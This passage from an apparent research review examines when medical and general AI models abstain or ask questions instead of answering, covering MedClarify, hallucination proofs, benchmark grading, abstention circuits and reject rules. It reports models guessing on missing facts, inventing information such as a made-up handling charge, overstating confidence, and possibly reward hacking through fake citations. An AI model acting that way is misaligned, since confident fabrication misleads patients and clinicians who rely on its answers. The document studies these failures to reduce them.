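The extra choices led to 27 fewer correct diagnoses and two fewer wrong ones, and the drop of two could easily be chance. In cases with complete evidence, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but this seems to be mainly because Qwen requested more information in half of those cases instead of giving a diagnosis. In cases that began with incomplete evidence, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28.

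A further experiment suggests one reason. For each of the 105 times that Qwen asked for an item while something was still hidden, Yang and Wu compared the effect of giving it that item with the effect of giving it one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases after receiving the item it chose and in 57% after receiving the random one. Those diagnoses were right 65% of the time with the chosen item and 67% with the random one. The difference in how often Qwen gave a diagnosis is on the edge of statistical significance, and each comparison used only one random draw. If the difference holds up, receiving the requested item makes Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis but doesn't make its diagnoses more reliable.

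### Choosing the next question

A better method of choosing questions might fix this. The standard one is expected information gain, which favours the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty on average. Let $D$ be the diagnosis, $H$ the entropy, and $a$ a possible answer to question $q$. The gain is

$$\text{IG}(q) = H(D) - \sum_a P(a)\, H(D \mid a)$$

Suppose a patient is suddenly short of breath. The likely causes are pneumonia (50%), a blood clot in the lung (25%) and heart failure (25%), so the entropy is 1.5 bits. For simplicity, assume that everyone with pneumonia has a fever and nobody with the other two conditions does. If the program asks about fever, "yes" confirms pneumonia, while "no" leaves two equally likely causes, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Both answers are equally likely, so an average of 0.5 bits remains and the gain is 1 bit.

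If a swollen calf identifies a clot just as reliably, "yes" would again settle the diagnosis, but it has only a 25% chance. "No" would leave pneumonia twice as likely as heart failure, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. On average, 0.69 bits would remain. The gain is therefore 0.81 bits, less than for fever, so the program should ask about fever first. Asking whether the patient is breathless would gain nothing, because the answer is already known.

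A doctor might still start with the calf because a clot in the lung can kill within hours. Information gain doesn't account for that danger, since it gives finding every diagnosis equal importance.

Wong and colleagues built MedClarify around this calculation. At each turn, a language model lists five possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score. It then writes questions that could separate the leading diagnosis from each of the others, plus one that looks for causes not yet on the list. For every question, the model produces two new lists of diagnoses, one assuming the patient answers "yes" and one assuming "no". The program compares the lists, asks the question with the best score, and updates its probabilities with the answer. It stops after ten questions, or earlier if one diagnosis is far enough ahead.

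Information gain makes up half of the score. The other half rewards questions whose two answers point to different branches of medicine, and questions that keep the search broad. MedClarify also simplifies the information gain formula by giving "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, however likely each answer is. In the example, this would raise the gain from the calf question to 1.04 bits and put it ahead of the fever question. The simplification overrates questions with an unlikely but decisive answer. This is an error by the standard of information theory, but it may still be useful when the unlikely answer points to a clot.

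The researchers hid one kind of information at a time from 469 written cases and had Llama 3.3 70B diagnose the patients without asking questions. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and by 16.6 without imaging. Hiding either the symptoms or the physical examination lowered it by about 7 points.

MedClarify lets the model ask questions before it answers. On 170 cases based on the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was 11.5 points more accurate than answering immediately when laboratory results were missing, and 23.7 points more accurate when imaging was missing. These gains can't be subtracted from the losses above, because those losses cover all three collections of cases. A simpler system, which asked questions without scoring them first, gained only about two points when laboratory results were missing and about one point when imaging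 was missing.

The results changed when the researchers hid everything except the patient's basic details and main symptom. Across all the cases, MedClarify beat answering immediately by 26.9 points but the simpler system by only 5.7, so most of the benefit came from asking any questions at all. This makes sense because almost any question helps when nearly everything is missing, whereas most questions don't help when only a single scan is missing.

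In one of the published conversations, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest that had lasted an hour. The simpler system asked ten questions, nearly all about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and wrongly concluded that he had a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had been vomiting and whether he had recently drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

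The gains for laboratory results and imaging depend on how the patient was simulated. Another language model played the patient and had the full case file, so it could report a blood value or a scan finding on request. A real patient usually can't, so a clinician would have to order a test, which takes time, costs money and sometimes carries risk. The result is better evidence that MedClarify can identify which test is needed than that a conversation can replace one.

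MedClarify also has no way to stop without an answer, so it produces a ranked list of diseases every time. When almost everything about the patient was hidden at the start, it used nine of its ten questions on average and then ranked the right disease first in only 36% to 48% of cases, depending on the collection. The list's confidence scores offer some protection, and they were better calibrated than the simpler system's, with an expected calibration error of 0.16 instead of 0.37. But an error of 0.16 is still large enough to mislead a doctor who takes the percentages at face value.

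### When to stop asking

Deciding when to stop requires a standard for how much information is enough. For risk scores, ClinDet-Bench could provide one by checking whether any possible value of the missing items would change the category. Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to conversations. They built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, fixed rules determine the answer once certain facts are known. The difficulty of a problem is $k$, the smallest number of missing facts that together are guaranteed to determine the answer.

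The main measure is "final sufficiency", which is whether the facts a model collected leave only one possible answer. It doesn't depend on whether the model then answers correctly. A lucky guess on too little evidence therefore counts as a failure, so final sufficiency fits this report's definition of unsafe failure better than accuracy does.

In the logic problems, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one less than 1% of the time, but they had trouble judging how many facts were missing. When two facts were missing, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as they were too high. When they had to name the missing facts, no model found exactly the right set more than 40% of the time with two missing, or more than 20% with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little. In conversation, they often stopped before they had enough information.

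This finding differs from MedAbstain's, where models mostly answered as if nothing were missing. The difference is probably because Huang and colleagues asked the models outright how many facts were missing, which implies that some are. A patient asking about a headache wouldn't give that hint. Huang and colleagues also tested newer and larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The medical problems come from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks, with the last few steps hidden. In one tree, for pelvic pain, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked questions in the wrong order reached the right outcome less often, even when they eventually collected every fact they needed. The order may not fully explain this, because difficult cases could cause both poorly ordered questions and wrong answers. But question order remained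 one of the best predictors of accuracy after the researchers accounted for how many of the needed facts the model had collected, and it still mattered when the prompt included the decision trees.

A poor first question mattered less. In the logic problems, the researchers compared conversations in which the model asked for a needed fact in its first question with those in which it did so only in its second. For 12 of the 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups. When more facts were missing, success was more closely associated with how long a model kept asking questions.

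Collecting facts and using them also turned out to be separate skills. When the researchers gave several models the same finished games of Twenty Questions, some identified the hidden object much more reliably than others. Software could therefore ask excellent questions and still reach a bad diagnosis from the replies.

These tests treat every question as equally burdensome, but in medicine one question takes ten seconds and another requires a biopsy. If questions placed no burden on patients, the safest program would keep asking them indefinitely. A clinical version would need to weigh what an answer is likely to add against the burden on the patient of getting it.

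### What people leave out

Simulated patients answer each question truthfully from a file. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic because real patients may be vague, contradict themselves or bring up things nobody asked about.

Bean and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 participants written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source it liked.

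When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

Incomplete messages from the participants are part of the explanation. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined, the first message contained only some of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. In the other nine, the missing symptoms never came up, despite any questions the model asked. Participants left out details even though they had all of them on the page in front of them. People with a real illness may have more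 reason to be thorough, but they have no list of the relevant facts.

Incomplete messages were only one problem. Users also left relevant conditions out of their answers after the models had mentioned them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions. The finding with the widest reach is that when Bean and colleagues ran the scenarios with simulated users, the results did not predict how the human participants would fare. This is a reason to treat MedClarify's gains as provisional until someone repeats the experiment with patients.

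## Why language models answer when they do not know

When a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to the woman with the headache without asking about blood thinners, it may have failed to detect that a fact was missing. In that case, the model needs better training examples or an outside check. Alternatively, its internal computations may have contained signs of the gap, but it answered anyway. It then mainly needs a better way to turn those signs into an abstention.

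Researchers have studied this mostly with trivia, mathematics and reading tests, where they can be fairly sure which questions have an answer.

### Facts seen only once

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage produces hallucinations even if every sentence in the collection is true. They use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood. To illustrate this, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

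Their proof shows that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods, and to reject it otherwise. The model's error rate when it writes text then has a lower limit:

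$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate on the "is it valid?" test and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and in the training text.

The factor of two follows from the design of the test, in which each falsehood has a share of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. If the rule accepts a falsehood, the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice that share. Valid statements that the rule rejects also lead to errors. The model has to give low-probability statements about as much total probability as the training text does. Because falsehoods vastly outnumber valid statements, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

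Pretraining pushes the miscalibration measure $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, and it makes errors hard to avoid. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the training text very badly.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the argument gives a more specific prediction. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates how often the next item will be one never seen before. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has still learned from the text to state birthdays. With at least 99% probability,

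$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose there are 100 million examples and 20% are one-off birthdays. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the corrections take away about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and a model with $\delta$ near zero makes errors at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the correction for sample size is larger than 20% and the formula guarantees nothing.

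A drug interaction described in a single case report is perhaps the closest medical equivalent, though drug effects follow patterns that a model can partly learn.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' revised account in *Nature*, cites follow-up experiments that largely confirm the link between hallucinations, one-off facts and calibration. It also discusses invented references, which the link doesn't explain. Models are notorious for these, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on publishers' pages and in other works' reference lists. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such details, much as models that process text in multi-letter tokens are bad at counting letters. How often a fact appears is therefore an incomplete guide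 to whether a model will get it right.

Some researchers hold that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because abstaining also counts as failing to match the truth, and that program would abstain on most inputs.

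The pretraining argument covers medical knowledge that the model never learned, but not the woman's use of a blood thinner, which training text could not reveal. Kalai and colleagues leave out errors that depend on facts outside the prompt, though they mention them as a possible extension. Their argument about grading applies more directly to her case.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give better answers. Many of these training methods reduce hallucinations, but a lot remain. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is because developers use test scores to choose between models, data and training methods, and most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, and an abstention earns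 none.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might get three or four points while a fair reply containing a hallucination gets five or six.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column gives the score after subtracting a point for every wrong answer.

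| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini did better than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower score on the ordinary test was therefore due to abstaining rather than a lack of knowledge.

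Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. Suppose a model assigns a diagnosis a 60% chance of being correct. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake loses one point, so answering earns 0.2 points on average and the model should answer. At $t = 0.9$ a mistake loses nine points, so answering earns $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3.0$ points on average, while abstaining earns zero.

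Some school exams already penalize wrong answers. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does. In medicine, for example, a wrong insulin dose can do far more harm than a wrong name for a rash. Kalai and colleagues consider matching penalties to harm impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the user and the purpose. They think even an arbitrary confidence threshold is useful if the question states it, since a good model should be able to adapt to any threshold.

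### Does changing the score change the answers?

To test the remedy, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models in February 2026. They also tried a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The published scores imply these rates when the question says nothing about grading:

| Model | Right, alone | Wrong, alone | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
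|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the grading rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero.

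Stating a penalty of one point for each wrong answer also helped without the safeguard. With the penalty applied, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than they would have scored by abstaining on every question.

These results support the claim that the usual scores discourage caution. They also show that incentives when answering are only part of the problem. The models were told the penalty for a mistake and still answered too often, either because earlier training had reinforced answering or because they overestimated their chance of being correct.

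*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a related objection. Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model can hardly retrieve the facts in either case, but the honest answer differs between the two kinds of question, so a change in behaviour would be hard to attribute to a difference in knowledge.

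The claim that public leaderboards influence which models companies release has also been argued more than measured. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy. Human ratings may matter too. *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that human raters, whose judgements developers use in training, tend to prefer replies that agree with them. A model might therefore agree with a patient who has already decided on ibuprofen, whatever the benchmarks reward.

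Stated penalties also have a practical limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A hospital can put a threshold into the instructions its software sends with every question, but a person asking from home usually won't include one.

### What reasoning training does

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores typically depend on whether the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem is correct, so this training might encourage models to guess rather than abstain, as benchmarks can.

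*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, others have no known answer, and many leave out a necessary fact. For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A reply counted as an abstention even if it only expressed uncertainty or gave a partial answer.

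Larger models abstained barely more often than small ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where such training improves performance. The average comes from only two pairs of models, and another language model graded the responses, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

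Two further experiments support this result. The researchers tested one family of models, Tülu 3, after each training stage and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. When they let the reasoning models think for longer before answering, accuracy rose but abstention stayed the same or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, a proprietary model, gave mixed results.

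The models almost never abstained on MediQ, the only medical dataset in the collection. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since the opening information is often enough to solve a MediQ case. But the Tülu experiment suggests that models have a specific weakness with incomplete questions. Its early training made models better at abstaining on most kinds of question but worse on those that lacked a necessary fact. The researchers think the training examples contained too few incomplete questions. Ahmed and colleagues propose a similar cause for mirages.

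*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on math problems that the dataset's makers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key number. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. Their chains of reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

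In some failures, the model made up the missing information. One model, asked about the saving on an appliance from a television advertisement, invented a $9.99 handling charge and used it to calculate an answer. In the others, the model repeatedly detected that the problem lacked information but kept reasoning until it ran out of its 10,000 tokens.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it abstained at least once when interrupted. When asked to explain why the problem was unsolvable, it often gave the correct reason. But that request is a strong hint, and a model given many chances to abstain will sometimes do so by luck.

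A second kind of evidence does not depend on the hint. The researchers trained probes to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the model's activations. For most of the models, the probes were right more than 80% of the time by the end of the reasoning. The activations therefore contain usable information about the gap. Whether the model "knows" about the gap depends partly on how the word is defined, because a probe can detect a pattern that the model itself barely uses.

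Liu and colleagues monitored models' activations and steered the models towards abstaining when the activations indicated that a problem was unsolvable. In the weakest model, abstention rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell from 62% to 61%. In the strongest, abstention rose from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell from 67% to 65%.

Reasoning training doesn't have to make models guess. o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini are both reasoning models, but o4-mini abstained on 3% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-mini on 63%. In the mathematics study, the two Qwen3 models abstained more than the three models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, although all five reason at length. The behavior that developers reward seems to matter more than whether the model reasons. However, SimpleQA tests obscure facts, so GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate there doesn't show that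 it would recognize when a blood test is missing.

### Inside the decision to answer

If the activations contain signs that information is missing, something in the model must override them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts responsible in ten small open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three general, non-clinical datasets: questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions whose answer requires several documents, one of which the dataset's makers had removed.

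Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The researchers collected the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ for question $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of abstention tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all other tokens. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. In one unanswerable example the margin was 3.25, which makes the most likely answer token about 26 times as probable as the most likely abstention token. The sign of the margin at the first token matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

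On average, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two imperfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.81. However, the difference was often too small to bring the margin below zero.

The next step was to find where the margin comes from. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and a block that further processes the numbers representing each word. Each component adds its output to a running total. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of the components' contributions, some pushing towards an answer and some towards abstention.

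To find the components that influence whether a model answers or abstains, the researchers fitted each component with an adjustable gate that scales its output between zero and full strength. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates to close in one run and to open in another. Most gates moved as pushed, but some did not. Those that stayed open when pushed to close belonged to components that promote answering, and those that stayed closed when pushed to open belonged to components that promote abstention. Together these components make up the circuit, which covered a median of 5.2% of each model.

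The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers. Whether the model answers or abstains, the running total rises towards an answer until about 80% of the way through the layers. It then drops sharply if the model abstains, but if the model wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% and then drops too late to reverse the decision.

The gates give indirect evidence of these roles, so the researchers also strengthened each group of components by up to three times and watched what the models did.

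| Change to the model | Answered unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthened components that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Strengthened components that promote abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Both groups had the expected effect. At ten times the normal strength or more, the components that promote answering almost eliminated needless abstention. The other components never eliminated false answers, even at a thousand times the normal strength, so they seem to work only as a correction.

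When the researchers removed the components that promote answering, the models mostly switched from abstaining to answering, the opposite of what the components' name suggests. Removal also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components evidently both push the model to answer and carry much of the information about whether an answer exists. "Early push, late correction" therefore describes the timing fairly well but oversimplifies what each part does.

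Using the circuit's components separately worked better than using their sum. The researchers trained a small network to decide from the individual contributions whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the model's own margin. A similar network that used randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. Another detector, which used the models' full activations, was right 79% of the time.

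Needless abstentions fell from 32% to 12.7%. Judging from the published accuracy figures, false answers fell much less, from about 30% to 25%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering more of the answerable questions, which is useful but improves safety less than the overall gain suggests. A hospital could set a stricter threshold to reduce false answers, but the network would then answer fewer of the answerable questions. On two question sets not used in training, the average gain shrank to 6.9 points.

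Models may also answer because they fail to detect that they lack information. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research on the inside of models that traced hallucinations to circuits that recognise familiar people, places and other entities. When such a circuit misfires, the model answers as if it had the facts. In medicine, this might happen with a common drug whose name appears throughout the training text but whose dose in kidney failure is rarely mentioned. A circuit that responds to the familiar name would not detect that the dose was unfamiliar.

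### Reading a model's confidence

Software could ignore the model's own decision and use a confidence figure to decide whether to show an answer. This figure commonly comes from the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, or from a percentage that the model writes when asked how sure it is.

Token probabilities can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter. OpenAI found this for GPT-4 after pretraining, but calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, according to results that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for open-ended answers, because a model can phrase the same diagnosis in many ways and its probability is divided among them. Each wording can therefore have a low probability even when the diagnosis as a whole has a high one.

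Written confidence percentages avoid this problem, but the model generates them like any other text. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that some large models' percentages did not reflect how often they were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025. Good calibration would not be enough to prevent false answers either, since, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

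There is little evidence on medical questions. In the MedAbstain experiments, phi-4's token probabilities shifted when a fact was missing, even though the model rarely abstained. In the MedClarify experiments, the confidence scores were too inaccurate to be taken literally. The two studies used different models and cases, so comparing them can't establish whether token probabilities or confidence scores are the better measure of uncertainty.

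Either figure depends on what the prompt contains. A model may be right to be 95% confident that people with a headache can take ibuprofen, but the woman's own risk depends mostly on whether she takes a blood thinner. Asking her whether she does would reveal more about her risk than any confidence figure calculated from her first message.

### Training that rewards abstention

Developers can penalize wrong answers in training as well as in tests. The simplest scheme gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. But a model trained with a fixed penalty learns only one level of caution, and making it more cautious means retraining it. A more flexible model would adjust its caution to the confidence level required in the prompt.

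An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, tried to teach this and failed. Its models abstained equally often whatever the prompt required. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards:

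$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and the other four are abstentions. Each mistake earns −1 when the required confidence is 50% and −9 when it is 90%. After the division, each mistake counts as −1 and each abstention as +1 in both cases. This removes the larger penalty, so the model never learns that the required confidence in the prompt matters. Groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would preserve some of the difference, but they were rare in training.

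He and colleagues removed the division. But the penalty grows without limit as the required confidence approaches 100%, so a few questions with huge penalties could then dominate the training. They therefore shrank the reward and the penalty by the same factor when the required confidence was high, and shrank them gradually more as training went on. This doesn't change how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

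The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. The first two columns of results come from the paper, and the last two are derived from them.

| Confidence required | Abstained | Right, of answers given | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 68% | about 55% | about 26% |
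| 90% | 49% | 81% | about 41% | about 10% |

Raising the requirement removed about 16 wrong answers and about 14 right ones per 100 questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with losing a right one. At the strictest setting, 81% of the model's answers were right, short of the 90% target.

The training reduced accuracy only slightly. When prompted to answer every question, the model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained in the usual way. For versions with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. The model therefore loses right answers almost entirely because the user asks for caution, and the user can reverse this loss by changing a number.

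The gains were uneven. On school mathematics, the model's accuracy never fell below the level required. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short by 38 percentage points on average, barely better than the usual model's 39. It abstained more on these questions, but the answers it gave were rarely right. A model can check its working in arithmetic but has no working to check when it recalls an obscure fact. Much of medicine, such as rare side effects and interactions, is closer to recalling obscure facts.

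Deciding whether to answer may be hardest when a model has partial knowledge. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* found that models with about 4 billion parameters could match leading models in calibration, and one reason it gives is that a small model can recognise its limits more easily. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in it, while a model that has learned some must judge whether it has learned enough. Large models have been trained on a great deal of text about almost every disease, so in medicine they will usually have to make that judgement.

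## Rules that make a system withhold an answer

A hospital that buys a finished risk score or image classifier usually can't retrain it to abstain, but it can add a rule that checks each output before anyone sees it. C. K. Chow analysed the classic version, the reject option, in 1970. Under this rule, the system abstains when every possible answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining.

### Comparing the costs

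Suppose software tests for a serious disease. Missing the disease costs 50 units of harm, a false alarm costs 1, and passing the case to a doctor costs 0.5. If the patient's risk is $p$, the expected costs are

$$\text{“no disease”}: 50p \qquad \text{“disease”}: 1-p \qquad \text{abstaining}: 0.5$$

"No disease" has the lowest expected loss when the risk is below 1%, and "disease" has the lowest when the risk is above 50%. The software abstains between these thresholds. At a risk of 10%, for example, "no disease" has an expected loss of 5 and "disease" has one of 0.9, both higher than the loss assigned to a doctor's time. If that loss were more than about 0.98, the software would never abstain, because one of the two answers would always have a lower expected loss.

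Some systems use a trigger that ignores these costs. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an experiment in which a chest X-ray classifier abstained on a finding if the entropy of its probability was too high. Entropy is highest at 50% and falls equally on both sides, so a threshold might withhold every answer with a probability between 30% and 70%. With the costs above, the software would then display "no disease" for a patient with a 20% risk, at an expected cost of 10, twenty times the cost of abstaining.

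A more basic weakness of Chow's rule is that it depends on an accurate probability. Suppose a patient has not had a blood test, the software fills in a normal result, and the model reports a risk of 0.5%. The expected cost of answering "no disease" then appears to be 0.25, so the software gives that answer. If the risk averaged over the possible test results is really 5%, the expected cost is 2.5 and the software should have abstained. Adjusting the costs would hardly help, because any setting that withheld this patient's result would also withhold the results of everyone whose risk really is 0.5%.

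### Error and coverage

People rarely agree on what a missed disease costs compared with a doctor's time. Selective prediction avoids the question by ranking cases by confidence and answering only those above a threshold. Developers then report two figures for each threshold:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad\qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answers given}}$$

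The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients.

| Coverage | Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective error | Cases left for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 90% | 900 | 63 | 7% | 100 |
| 70% | 700 | 28 | 4% | 300 |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 800 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as 99% accurate without mentioning that it leaves four in five patients to the clinicians. A rival that is 96% accurate at 90% coverage would be much better, since this system is only 93% accurate at that coverage.

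The curve of error against coverage also shows whether the confidence figure is related to correctness. If it weren't, the error would stay at 10% in every row. In Yang and Wu's experiment, when Qwen could also ask for information, its coverage fell from 68.5% to 54%, and the share of its diagnoses that were right fell from 77% to 72% instead of rising.

The chest X-ray classifier did better. Yesil reports that its balanced error was 25% to 36% lower when it answered only 70% of cases than when it answered all of them. Balanced error is the average of the share of diseased cases missed and the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged. The published gains suggest that it fell from roughly a quarter to a little under a fifth. Abstaining helped, but the remaining answers were still far from safe to use unchecked.

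### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the truth. The developer starts with calibration cases, which have known diagnoses and played no part in the model's training. *Knowing When to Abstain* set aside 30% of its questions for this. Each case gets a score based on the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis:

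$$s(x, y) = 1 - f(x)_y$$

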